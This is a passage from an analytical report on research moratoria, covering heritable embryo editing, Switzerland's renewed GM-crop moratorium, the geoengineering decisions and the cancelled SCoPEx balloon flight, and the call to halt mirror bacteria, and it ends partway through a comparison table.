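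In the meantime, they wanted countries to strengthen their legal prohibitions on clinical use, universities and funders to deny rewards to researchers who pursued unauthorised work, and suppliers to restrict access to the equipment and materials such work requires. Suppliers could find this hard to do without hindering legitimate laboratories, which use much of the same equipment. ISCT added that the bodies had set out principles for governing any future use.

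When they announced the call, the three bodies did not name any finding that would end the moratorium early, or anyone to review it. They also did not say what would happen in 2035 if the technique were still unsafe, or if it were safe but the public remained divided. A scientist who solved the problem of missed cells in 2029 would have no way to ask for an earlier decision.

The three organisations that issued the 2025 call had interests similar to those of Lanphier's group in 2015, when he chaired one of them. They warned that premature heritable editing could damage the credibility of genetic medicine as a whole, which is their members' business. Their fear may be justified, and it doesn't make their scientific objections wrong. But they were asking other people to stop, whereas the biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 stopped experiments they wanted to do themselves.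 The organisations' willingness to wait ten years is therefore weaker evidence of how serious they thought the danger was.

The three bodies restated their position in November 2025, after news reports about companies that wanted to make heritable editing acceptable. In ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, they rejected the claim that "the technology is ready" and urged governments to prevent patients from travelling abroad for it. They now said that heritable editing must remain off limits until there were strong systems of governance, a compelling medical justification and evidence of safety across several generations.

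The bodies wanted that evidence to come from studies of monkeys or other primates over many generations. Monkeys take years to reach breeding age, so such studies could easily outlast the ten years. The bodies warned that even then it would be uncertain whether the results applied to humans, and the ethical concerns would remain.

In August 2026, Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, argued against heritable editing "for at least the next 10 years", and until global rules existed and society reached a consensus, so ten years was now a minimum. Hunt heads the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine. Counting ten years from August 2026 also moves the end date more than a year past the one in the original call. The slip is small and may be only loose wording, but a researcher who distrusts temporary halts would expect it.

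### The embryo studies of 2026 and the critics

In June 2026 scientists reported using base editing on single-cell human embryos, or zygotes. Base editing is a newer method that changes individual letters of DNA and often works better than earlier forms of CRISPR. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) notes that doctors had treated a baby with a customised base editor the year before, without editing an embryo. Some scientists were worried about the new work, as Tangermann (2026) reported in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*. The editing also introduced new errors, according to a news item listed by ISCT under the headline "Base editing in human embryos fixes some mutations and creates others".

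These experiments were possible because most of the calls did not cover laboratory research. Lanphier's 2015 proposal would have stopped the experiments, and scientists would not have learned how much the method had improved or what damage it still caused. The results gave both sides better evidence about safety but did not resolve the moral objections.

Some critics think ten years is too long, or at least that nobody should tie the decision to a date. James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, told Gizmodo that parents should be able to use the technique once it is "safe, effective, and voluntary", and that existing medical regulators can judge this. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, accepted that the tools would be too crude for at least ten years. But he expects safety to stop being an obstacle eventually, and he doubts that unequal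 access will stop the technology, because it has never stopped one before.

Others doubt that ten years will be enough, or that anyone will use them well. Kerry Bowman, a bioethicist at the University of Toronto, asked "to what end?" He could see the point of ten years of concentrated public debate but thought the subject would more likely be shelved. He would prefer no heritable editing until there is wider agreement. His objection is serious because the three bodies asked for dialogue without saying who would organise it or pay for it.

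Marsha Michie, a bioethicist at Case Western Reserve University, raised a problem with the scope of a moratorium. Somatic treatments might accidentally change a patient's eggs or sperm, and editing a fetus might also alter some of the mother's cells. A moratorium defined only by whether a change can be inherited might therefore affect treatments that its supporters want to protect.

National rules remain uneven. South Africa's research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected. A debate in Pretoria in October 2026 ended without a decision. Wits University reports that no country has a law explicitly permitting the practice. That does not make it illegal everywhere, however, and South African lawyers disagree about what their statute forbids. Also in October 2026,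 Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called for standards backed by credible international oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

### The US budget provision

While scientists argued about voluntary moratoria, the US Congress imposed a binding halt with very little discussion. It added a provision to the fiscal 2016 agriculture budget, which also funds the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and has kept renewing that provision. The provision relies on the FDA's application process for clinical trials. Anyone who wants to test an unapproved drug or biological product on people must first apply to the FDA, and the trial can normally begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects.

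The fiscal 2026 version, in the U.S. Congress's *H.R. 5371*, bars the FDA from spending money even to acknowledge an application for research in which scientists intentionally create or modify a human embryo to include a heritable change. The law treats any such application as never received, so the 30-day review period never starts and officials cannot consider the application even if its safety data are perfect.

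Congress withheld money from the regulator, whose permission every trial needs, so the provision also stops privately funded trials. The funding pause on gain-of-function research, by contrast, left private laboratories free to continue. The provision does not apply to clinics abroad. The word "intentionally" deals with part of Michie's problem, because the provision does not cover a treatment that changes reproductive cells by accident.

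The provision lapses with each budget, like the one on embryo research, and its supporters nearly lost it in 2019. A House subcommittee left it out of its draft that May, two months after Lander's proposal, and the full committee restored it by voice vote in June (Roll Call, *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research*, 2019).

Nita Lowey, who chaired the committee, disliked the provision because it was "a blanket denial" that ignored the merits of each case. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, who carries a mutation that raises the risk of breast cancer, hoped research might one day remove the mutation from her family. But Sanford Bishop, who had taken the provision out, accepted it as a safeguard until the committees responsible for health policy wrote a proper law.

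Congress was still relying on the yearly provision in 2026. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House bill for fiscal 2027, which passed in June, includes it again. The provision's backers have never had to say what evidence would persuade them to let it lapse. Lander's group and the three therapy bodies gave their reasons and at least some conditions, but could not enforce them. Congress had the power to enforce conditions, and by barring the FDA from reading applications it also kept the agency from judging whether anyone had met the ones scientists had spent a decade writing.

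## Switzerland's five-year moratorium on genetically modified crops

In 2005, Swiss voters decided to keep genetically modified (GM) crops off the country's farms for five years. GM crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory, in older varieties usually by adding genes from another species. The Swiss parliament has since renewed the moratorium, usually for three to five years at a time, and it now runs until the end of 2030. The US Congress renews its more recent block on heritable-editing trials one year at a time.

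### What voters approved

On 27 November 2005, a majority of Swiss voters and cantons accepted a popular initiative, a citizens' proposal to amend the constitution. According to the Swiss government's message to parliament, *Botschaft zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (Bundesrat, 2009), the amendment banned the import and sale of GM seed and other GM plant material for use in farming, gardening or forestry, and of GM animals for food production, until 27 November 2010. Companies could still import approved GM food and animal feed.

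The initiative's backers wanted farmers to be able to market Swiss produce as GM-free, and they wanted the law to respect most people's dislike of GM food. They also wanted time to gather scientific evidence and write rules to protect conventional farms.

The moratorium stopped commercial growing but did not cover research. Scientists could still work in laboratories and greenhouses, and could plant field trials with the usual permits. The case is relevant to research pauses because the government paid for studies meant to inform what came next. People who call for a pause often say that society will use the time to learn, and the Swiss government started doing so within a week of the vote.

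The amendment set an end date but no conditions that had to be met before the moratorium ended. If parliament did nothing, the moratorium would lapse and companies could apply to sell GM seed under the existing licensing law, so inaction favoured opponents of the pause.

### What the research programme found

The government launched National Research Programme 59 (NRP 59, or PNR 59 in French) on 2 December 2005. PNR 59's *Utilité et risques de la dissémination des plantes génétiquement modifiées* (2013) describes 30 projects carried out between 2007 and 2011 with a budget of 12 million francs. Nineteen dealt with plant biotechnology and the environment, and the others covered economics, law, public opinion and risk management.

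Eleven projects looked for environmental risks. Nine research teams jointly studied GM wheat at two outdoor sites, one in Zurich and one in Pully, near Lausanne. They measured its effects on soil fungi and microbes, insects, wild grasses and neighbouring plants. Swiss scientists had developed the wheat with public money, and nobody planned to sell it.

None of the projects found an environmental risk that came from genetic modification itself. The GM wheat differed from conventional wheat in some ways, but for many traits the differences among conventional varieties were larger. The programme's reviewers also assessed more than 1,000 foreign studies. They found four kinds of harm: resistant pests, damage to other organisms, loss of biodiversity, and weeds after farmers overused herbicides. They concluded that conventional crops and poor farming could cause all four.

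The programme did no health experiments, because it lacked the time and money for long-term studies. Its reviewers found no evidence in the foreign literature that GM crops on the market had harmed people or animals, but they recommended long-term monitoring.

The economic findings gave farmers little reason to adopt GM crops quickly. GM and conventional crops could be grown on neighbouring Swiss farms, and keeping them apart would usually cost a small percentage of production costs. But the savings from growing GM crops roughly equalled the extra cost of seed and separation. Only 20 to 30 per cent of consumers would buy GM food, although 70 to 80 per cent wanted to be able to choose.

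Campaigners disputed the safety findings, as in GMWatch's *Swiss study concluding low risk from GMOs is based on industry data* (2012). This criticism is weak for the wheat trials, which used publicly funded plants and researchers, but stronger for the health conclusions, which relied entirely on studies done by others.

### Five extensions

Parliament has extended the moratorium five times. The Bundesrat's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2021) gives the history of the first three extensions and the case for the fourth. *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, from the federal biosafety committee (EFBS), gives the latest end date.

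| Parliament's decision | New end date | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | November 2013 | To wait for NRP 59 and write coexistence rules; no urgent demand for the crops |
| March 2013 | Late 2017 | Public opposition; GM-free farming as a mark of quality |
| June 2017 | End of 2021 | The same as in 2013 |
| March 2022 | End of 2025 | No political consensus; too little data on gene-edited plants; European rules still developing |
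| June 2025 | End of 2030 | More time to write a law on gene-edited plants and follow European developments |

In 2009 the government asked for the first extension so that NRP 59 could finish without undue political pressure and officials could turn its results into law. All the cantons agreed, but some wanted permanent rules after 2013 rather than another extension. Consumer and environmental organisations, along with most farmers' groups, wanted five more years instead of three.

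The programme published its results in August 2012. Its steering committee accepted that parliament might need another short extension to write the rules for growing GM crops, but advised it to create them before the moratorium ended. In March 2013, parliament extended the moratorium by four years as part of a farm policy package and instructed the government to write the coexistence rules in the meantime.

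In June 2016 the government proposed grouping GM crops in designated areas, according to *Legal bases and requirements*, a timeline from the federal environment office (BAFU). NRP 59 had recommended such zones to reduce costs. The government wanted to extend the moratorium to 2021 while it put the system in place. In 2017 parliament accepted the extension but clearly rejected the zones and the detailed coexistence rules, and it deleted its instruction to write such rules.

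Supporters of the moratorium have argued from the start that it must continue until Switzerland has workable coexistence rules. That was a fair reason for the first extension but a much weaker one after 2017, because parliament had chosen not to adopt such rules.

Infodienst Gentechnik's *Schweiz öffnet Moratorium ab 2024 für neue Gentechnik* (2022) notes that parliament did not pass the fourth extension until March 2022, after the moratorium had expired at the end of 2021. The lapse seems to have made no practical difference. The government had reported in 2021 that nobody had applied to sell GM seed, so no approved variety was ready for planting.

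This also helps to explain why automatic expiry did so little for opponents of the moratorium. It would have lapsed if parliament had done nothing, but its supporters had large majorities and few people felt worse off when it was renewed. Farmers' organisations, whose members would have grown the crops, supported it, and the Bundesrat found that it had had no discernible effect on the Swiss economy. Automatic expiry protects researchers or companies better when extending a pause would leave voters worse off.

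### Whether risk evidence could have ended the moratorium

When the government consulted interested groups about the fourth extension, 80 per cent of the 116 that gave a view supported it, including all 25 cantons that replied. Farmers' groups and food producers said the moratorium had built trust in Swiss products at home and abroad. *Switzerland extends moratorium*, from the non-GM food association Ohne Gentechnik, makes the same marketing argument, saying that genetic engineering and Swiss alp cheese "simply do not fit."

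Opponents of the pause had argued since 2009 that it did not improve safety. The Swiss academies of sciences considered the ordinary licensing law strict enough, and industry groups said the necessary science already existed. After NRP 59, they could add that the government's own programme had answered the safety question. In *Gentech-Moratorium* (2025), economiesuisse, the country's main business federation, called the latest extension unnecessary and a brake on progress.

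The record supports them on the use of risk evidence. The government cited the unfinished research programme as a main reason for the first extension. After the programme reported that the risks were low, parliament extended the moratorium for longer, citing public opinion and marketing instead. Parliament would almost certainly also have kept the halt if the programme had found a serious danger, so it is hard to think of a safety finding that would have ended it in 2013.

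In 2021 the government again cited missing evidence, this time about plants made by gene editing. This lack of evidence could justify delaying those plants, but not the older GM crops that NRP 59 had reviewed. By then the academies, the universities and the Swiss National Science Foundation, which had run NRP 59, had stopped arguing the point. They took no explicit position on the extension, saying the decision did not rest on scientific criteria.

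This does not mean the original campaigners misled anyone. They had said openly that they wanted to protect the GM-free label and respect public opinion, and they never promised to accept the crops if scientists found them safe. Bernard Lehmann and Eva Reinhard, who headed the federal agriculture office, similarly thought the debate should now turn from safety to the crops' ecological, economic and social merits. In their essay, published with the results of PNR 59, they also accepted that GM-free production had commercial advantages and that no existing GM variety solved Swiss farming's particular environmental problems.

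The unwritten condition for ending the moratorium was probably demand for GM products. The programme found that people became more willing to buy GM food when it offered them a visible benefit, such as a lower price. A crop that farmers badly wanted might have divided the moratorium's supporters, but another reassuring safety study would not have. If the government had said in 2009 that ending the moratorium depended on demand, scientists would have had less reason to expect their results to decide the matter.

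The constitution gives the government a further reason to keep setting end dates. PNR 59 concluded that a long-term moratorium would require a constitutional amendment, because under existing law farmers are supposed to be able to grow both modified and unmodified crops. In 2021 the government argued that its extension was constitutional because, unlike a general ban, it was temporary and limited to certain uses. American health officials had similarly found it easier to defend an "indefinite" moratorium on fetal tissue transplants than a permanent ban. The Swiss parliament can extend its moratorium for decades as long as each law covers only a few years.

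### Field trials during the halt

Swiss field research continued during the moratorium, though there had been little of it before. The federal technology institute in Zurich had run one GM wheat trial before the vote, in 2004 and 2005. NRP 59 then paid for the larger trials in Zurich and Pully. A legal complaint delayed the Pully trial until 2009, and vandals damaged part of the Zurich site in June 2008.

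The government added 3 million francs to the programme's budget to protect the plants. For every franc the scientists spent on research in the trials, they spent another 0.78 francs on security. PNR 59 reported that Swiss researchers and companies were doing most of their field trials abroad because of the high costs at home. Its steering committee recommended permanent protected sites, and the government opened one in Zurich in 2014. By mid-2021 officials had approved eight trials there of wheat, barley, potatoes, apples and maize.

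The academies had warned that a longer moratorium would make Switzerland a worse place for research, but they conceded in 2009 that they could not show this with statistics. The Bundesrat found no significant fall in field trials and no harm to laboratory work. The seed company Syngenta moved its plant biotechnology research to the United States in 2004, before the vote. Vandalism, lawsuits and public hostility would have made trials expensive even without the moratorium, so it is hard to isolate the moratorium's effect. It may still have discouraged applied work, since scientists could not expect Swiss farmers to plant the resulting crops. Most of the trials at the protected site were basic research.

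The Swiss moratorium allowed more scope than most moratoria for the risk research that Herzog and Parson recommend, and scientists used the time well. However, Parliament had never committed to acting on their findings.

### Gene editing and the new deadline

Breeders can use CRISPR to make small changes to a plant's DNA, often without adding genes from another species. Some of the resulting plants are almost impossible to tell apart from conventional ones. Swiss law treats gene-edited plants as GM, so the moratorium covers them, but many people who accept the moratorium on older GM crops want different rules for edited ones.

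Parliament nearly exempted gene-edited plants during the debate on the fourth extension. The lower house rejected the exemption by a large majority. The upper house split 21–21, and its president broke the tie in favour, according to economiesuisse's *Neue Verfahren in der Gentechnik*. Parliament then accepted a compromise that the lower house's science committee had worked out with the farmers' union. The moratorium would continue until the end of 2025, but the government would draft approval rules by mid-2024 for edited plants that contained no foreign DNA.

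The government missed the mid-2024 deadline, which the science committee had chosen to give parliament time to debate the rules before the moratorium expired. The committee, the Kommission für Wissenschaft, Bildung und Kultur des Nationalrates, recounts the delays in *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums* (2024). Ministers first moved the date to mid-2025 so they could study a proposal from the European Commission. In September 2024 they decided to write a separate law, which they planned to send to parliament in early 2026, leaving too little time for that debate.

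The committee proposed a two-year extension and insisted that it should not slow down the new law, while the government argued for five years. Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* reports that the lower house approved five years by 153 votes to 42 in March 2025. According to Swissinfo, nobody in the upper house voted against it. The government had missed its own deadline, yet it received more extra time than the committee had first proposed. The longer term may prove realistic, but it also removed the pressure of an early expiry date.

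The United States and Canada have objected too, telling the World Trade Organization after the fourth extension that the moratorium was protectionist and broke trade rules. The Swiss government maintains that the moratorium's legality under those rules is uncertain.

In June 2026 the European Parliament approved looser rules for gene-edited plants. *Gentech* (Schuller 2026) explains that the rules divide these plants into two groups. Breeders can treat a plant as conventional if it has only a limited number of changes that could also have arisen through ordinary breeding. They must label the seed, but shops don't have to label food made from it. Plants with more extensive changes still need a risk assessment and a licence.

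The Swiss parliament had extended the moratorium partly to see what the EU would do, and it learned much of this with more than four years of the extension left. Both sides in Switzerland then called for action, with industry groups praising the European rules and opponents of the crops seeking protection from those rules. The opponents had already launched a popular initiative for strict rules in September 2024, according to AgbioInvestor's *Swiss GMO Moratorium to be Extended* (2024).

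Ueli Schmezer, a member of parliament on the board of an association for GM-free food, fears that imports will soon leave Swiss consumers unsure what they are eating. Swiss law forbids importing undeclared GM products, so Schmezer wants the government to develop tests for edited plants and check imports across the country. Testing will be difficult because ordinary laboratory methods cannot show whether a small genetic change came from gene editing or natural mutation.

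## Pauses with a condition and no date: geoengineering and mirror bacteria

The Swiss parliament has set an end date for every extension of its moratorium on GM crops, but it has never named a test the crops could pass. In 2008 and 2010, governments set a condition but no end date when they agreed that geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, should wait until scientists understood it better. A group of scientists took the same approach in 2024 to mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. Such a pause cannot expire before anyone has learned anything, but it may never end if the evidence needed to lift it can come only from the work that has stopped.

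### The decisions of 2008 and 2010

The Convention on Biological Diversity is a treaty to protect species and ecosystems. Almost every country has joined it, though the United States has not. In 2008 its members considered ocean fertilisation, which means adding iron or other nutrients to the sea so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. In October 2010 they turned to geoengineering in general, which they provisionally defined as any technology that deliberately reduces sunlight or absorbs carbon on a large scale and may affect biodiversity. The definition excluded capturing carbon dioxide from fossil fuels before it reaches the air.

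The table compares the 2008 text, as ETC Group (2024) quotes it, with the 2010 text in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*.

| | Ocean fertilisation, 2008 | Geoengineering, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A request to members, with other governments urged to follow | An invitation to governments to "consider the guidance" |
| Evidence needed | An adequate scientific basis, including an assessment of risks | An adequate scientific basis, and appropriate consideration of environmental, social, economic and cultural effects |
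| Rules needed | A global, transparent and effective system of control | The halt applies "in the absence of" such a system |
| Exception | Small scientific studies in coastal waters | Small scientific studies in a controlled setting |

Neither decision binds governments as the treaty does, and the 2010 wording is especially weak. Politicians and campaigners have still treated the decisions as moratoria. ETC Group reported at the time that Germany's environment minister, who was presiding over the 2008 meeting, announced a "de facto moratorium".

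The conditions are also unclear. Under the 2008 text, ocean fertilisation must wait until both the science is adequate and rules are in place. Read literally, the 2010 text would let geoengineering go ahead once either condition was met, because the halt applies only while there are no rules and lasts only until the science is adequate. ETC Group (2010) read it more strictly, as a prohibition that holds until governments have met every condition.

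The members of the Convention on Biological Diversity did not appoint a body to declare the conditions met, and in 2010 they suggested that a system for controlling geoengineering might belong under another treaty. In 2012 they recorded that there was "no common understanding" of where to put it. They also found large gaps in knowledge, and no single technique that met basic criteria for effectiveness, safety and affordability. In 2016 they noted that very few governments had answered a request to report what they had done to carry out the 2010 decision.

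Outsiders have had to judge for themselves whether the conditions have been met. In October 2010, the countries that regulate dumping at sea under separate agreements adopted a framework for assessing ocean fertilisation research. According to *LC/LP Agrees on Ocean Fertilization* (2010), a commentary on a geoengineering politics blog, this appeared to meet the scientific condition but not the one on governance. That was a sensible reading, but no official had the authority to confirm it.

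### How both camps have cited the text

Opponents of geoengineering research have sought to build on the 2010 decision. ETC Group told delegates in *Geoengineering at COP 13*, a briefing for the 2016 meeting, that the decision "remains valid" and that they should strengthen it. The campaigners were still citing the 2008 decision in 2024.

Supporters of research have questioned the decision's quality or interpreted it narrowly. Two researchers at a Japanese electricity industry institute argued that the delegates in 2010 were poorly informed and negotiated in haste. ETC Group replied that the subject was indeed new to diplomats, but disputed the criticism. Germany's federal environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2019), pointed out that the decision covers only activities that may affect biodiversity, so the smallest experiments generally fall outside it.

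The two sides therefore disagree about what the moratorium covers. ETC Group wrote that the exception for small studies would allow computer modelling, which suggests that it thought even simulations needed an exemption. The German agency thought that a tiny outdoor experiment usually didn't need one.

### The SCoPEx balloon

The best-known attempt at such an experiment was Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx. David Keith and Frank Keutsch planned to release a small quantity of particles from a high-altitude balloon and measure how they behaved. Particles like these might one day cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space.

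In 2019 Harvard appointed an outside committee to advise on SCoPEx. According to Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*, the committee devised a four-part review of the project's finances, technical and scientific merit, legality, and engagement with the public. SCoPEx had a named group that could examine a particular experiment and recommend for or against it, which the convention lacked.

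The first flight was due to leave the Esrange space centre near Kiruna, in northern Sweden, in June 2021, and would have tested only the balloon and its equipment. The Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned company that runs the site, stressed in its *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021) that the flight would release no material. The company said it would not carry out the flight without the committee's approval, and it kept the final decision for itself.

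That February the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous people of the region, wrote to the committee together with Swedish environmental groups. In their *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, they complained that nobody had consulted the Sámi or Swedish society at large, and warned that the technology could have catastrophic consequences. The council also wanted such research to wait for full global consensus, according to *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), a study of its intervention. This condition is stricter than either of the convention's, and it is hard to imagine anyone meeting it.

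On 31 March the company called off the flight. The committee recommended suspending equipment tests in Sweden until it could make a final recommendation (The Watchers, 2021). It wanted to hear from people in Sweden first and expected this to delay the launch until 2022 (The Jakarta Post, *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled*, 2021).

Further consultation was unlikely to produce agreement. Kahn and Levien (2021) reported in *SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun* that Åsa Larsson-Blind, the Saami Council's vice-president, accepted that the first test carried limited risk. She opposed developing solar geoengineering anywhere, and objected to the test as "a piece of the puzzle" in that development. The council had declined to meet the researchers because people might take the meeting for a negotiation over a few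 adjustments that would make the tests acceptable. Keith replied that most climate scientists did not share the council's view of the dangers, and that his team had consulted Swedish researchers and the government.

Keith's answer addressed the risk of the experiment, which was not what they disagreed about. The study of the intervention gives a practical reason for the council's refusal. Indigenous groups have often found that they can stop a project only at the start, before others have invested too much for it to be cancelled easily. A promise to judge each step on its merits does little to reassure people who expect each step to make the next one harder to refuse.

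The flight never took place. The Saami Council gathered support from more than 30 Indigenous organisations for a letter asking Harvard to abandon the whole project. In August 2023 the researchers told the committee that they had suspended their work. Shaw and Stock report in *An Update on SCoPEx* that Keutsch announced on 18 March 2024 that he was no longer pursuing the experiment. They expected Harvard to use the balloon platform for unrelated research.

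The SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) closed the same day. It recommended that Harvard set "clear criteria and decision points" for any future launch. Researchers and opponents could have used such criteria in 2021, when a halt began that was expected to last about a year but became permanent.

Shuchi Talati, who co-chaired the committee in its last two years, reports that some advocates of research and some opponents now point to SCoPEx as proof that nobody can govern small, early experiments. Talati disagrees with both. *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024), written by the committee's members, argues that standardised or centralised rules, set up in advance, could reduce the tension. The committee's experience supports this, because it began work years after the scientists had conceived the project and had to invent its procedure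 while people were already arguing over the result.

### Whether a pause can allow its own evidence

There is a good case that outdoor research can proceed under the 2010 decision. Its drafters exempted small studies so that scientists could gather specific data, and a balloon that releases nothing can hardly affect biodiversity. Researchers have also shown that local consent is possible. When Australian universities tested cloud brightening near the Great Barrier Reef, the local Indigenous organisation agreed to the test and one of its observers took part.

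The case against is that the permitted experiments cannot supply the evidence needed to end the pause. Governments want to know what geoengineering would do to ecosystems and societies. Releasing a small plume of particles can show how they behave in the air, which would improve computer models, but it cannot show what years of dimmed sunlight would do to rainfall or harvests. Only something close to full deployment could test that directly. The drafters also required a "controlled setting", and people can reasonably doubt whether the open stratosphere is one.

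The first answer is the better reading of the text, but the second describes what researchers face. They are allowed to run small experiments, but no number of these will prove the technology safe, so somebody eventually has to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Under the convention, nobody is responsible for that decision. When the US government paused gain-of-function funding, it avoided this problem by tying the end of the pause to a new policy rather than a scientific finding.

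A pause also does little to stop people who are willing to interpret its exceptions generously if no one has the authority to rule on them. In 2012 a private venture put iron into the Pacific off Haida Gwaii, in western Canada, with the consent of one of the two local Haida councils, though many Haida rejected the project. The convention had no body that could have ruled beforehand on whether the project counted as small-scale science.

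### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life uses one form of each almost exclusively. Proteins are built from left-handed amino acids, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. Chemists can make some of the opposite forms, but nobody has made an organism from them.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argued that immune systems and natural predators recognise bacteria partly by the handedness of their molecules. Mirror bacteria, whose molecules have the opposite handedness, might therefore escape both. They might cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and spread like an invasive species. The scientists called their analysis uncertain, but they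 could not rule out this outcome and doubted that any safeguard or treatment could contain it worldwide.

Some of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had wanted to create such organisms. Kate Adamala had worked towards mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Most of the group had at first doubted that the danger was serious.

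They wrote that nobody should create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". Until then, they recommended that governments not permit research aimed at creating them and that funders not pay for it. They also wanted to prevent a few of the final steps towards such an organism. They set no end date and did not say who would decide whether the condition had been met, and the halt continues by default. Some of them called this a ban in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, though they repeated the condition for reconsidering it.

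The signatories recommended no new restrictions on most current research, including making mirror molecules for medicine or basic science. They thought that most attempts to build ordinary cells from scratch should continue. They also suggested studying how the immune system responds to mirror molecules and how to detect mirror bacteria, neither of which requires building one.

This partly solves the problem that geoengineering faces, because scientists can collect relevant evidence without doing the forbidden work. Evidence that immune systems cope well with mirror molecules would weaken the signatories' argument, but it would not show how a living mirror organism would behave in soil, water or a human body. The only direct test is the experiment the signatories want to prevent, so evidence strong enough to lift the halt may never arrive. They seem prepared to accept that, since they see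 little to gain from mirror bacteria.

### Follow-up and objections

The signatories had promised to convene discussions, and several meetings followed. Nearly 100 researchers backed the call for caution after the Asilomar anniversary meeting of February 2025, according to Think Global Health. According to the Institut Pasteur, the chair of the host's ethics committee said at a conference in Paris that June that research to create mirror life "should not be pursued". The organisers planned further meetings in Manchester and Singapore.

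International bodies then took up the warning. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) repeated the scientists' condition and added that mirror molecules were "not a focus of concern". In the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, experts from many countries, including several from China, are preparing recommendations on where to place limits and who should act. These recommendations could establish who decides whether the condition has been met and by what procedure, which the original call did not.

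The most detailed objection came from Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Zhu (2025) accepted that banning the creation of dangerous organisms should be uncontroversial. But he thought mirror organisms were far beyond present science, and worried that the discussion had "abruptly shifted" to hard limits on basic research. Dozens of mirror molecules are already candidates for drugs against cancer and other diseases, partly because the body breaks them down slowly. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, also warned against restricting research too early, in remarks reprinted in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*.

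Others doubt the danger itself. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) quotes Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, as saying that nobody knows whether mirror organisms would survive outside controlled conditions. Another expert dismissed the threat because no one had come close to making a mirror organism. That is a reason for patience, but it does not rebut the signatories' case, because they wanted to act while the capability was still at least a decade away.

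The objection about limits is stronger, because the line between useful molecules and steps towards an organism is hard to draw. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which grew out of the original call, has warned that other kinds of research might unintentionally help someone create mirror life (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Workshop material from the National Academies includes a proposal for a series of barriers along the route, where scientists would stop and reassess the risks and benefits before anyone went further. This would replace a single verdict on safety with several smaller decisions, which somebody would still have to make.

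Funding has raised suspicions on both sides. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a discussion in Geneva where participants heard that American, Chinese and European public funders had supported the early research. Philanthropies concerned with threats to humanity's long-term survival have funded much of the recent work on its risks.

### Stopping before the capability exists

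Hardly anyone has defended making mirror bacteria, and no group is known to be trying. One reason is that very few people would lose anything by stopping. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay published with the 2024 warning, describes the work as a minor subfield with little funding. No treatment depends on mirror bacteria, since chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways. Several of the scientists most likely to attempt the work signed the call against it.

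The virologists whose grants the US government froze in 2014 had staff and half-finished experiments, so an open-ended pause threatened their careers. An open-ended halt on mirror bacteria threatens almost no one's career. Geoengineering falls between the two. It has no large industry to protect, but people who think the world may need it see harm in every year of warming that passes without better evidence about it.

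Adam Day of the United Nations University said in Geneva that regulators often give a technology serious attention only after markets have come to depend on it. The dispute over mirror biology fits this pattern, because the sharpest objections come from people who work on mirror molecules, a field that already has laboratories, drug candidates and companies.

The restraint also hasn't been tested hard, because nobody can yet make the mirror bacteria that scientists have agreed not to make. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to make them in 10 to 30 years. The United Nations' scientific advisers warned in March 2026 that continued progress could make this cheaper and easier, so that more people could try. The 2024 essay's forecast that it would take decades excluded the possibility of AI speeding up biology.

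## What the cases show about length, conditions and endings

These pauses stopped work as different as bomb tests and bird flu experiments, but their designers faced the same few choices. The table lists those choices and the outcomes up to early December 2026. Work that a pause never covered, such as laboratory studies of edited embryos, does not count as an exemption.

| Case | Stated length | Actual length | Exit criterion | Judge | Default at expiry | Exemptions | Enforcement | Later use |
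|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | None, but a meeting due in early 1975 | 7 months | Hazards evaluated or questions resolved | Scientists at Asilomar | No expiry date | None | Voluntary | Model of self-government, or needless alarm |
| Cambridge, 1976 | 3 months | About 6 months | Review of the health risk | City council, advised by residents | Work resumes | None | Council vote and good faith | Example of citizens judging science |
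| IVF research, 1980 | None | 13 years | Approval by an ethics board | Nobody, once the board closed | Halt continues | None | Federal funding | Example of an unannounced ban |
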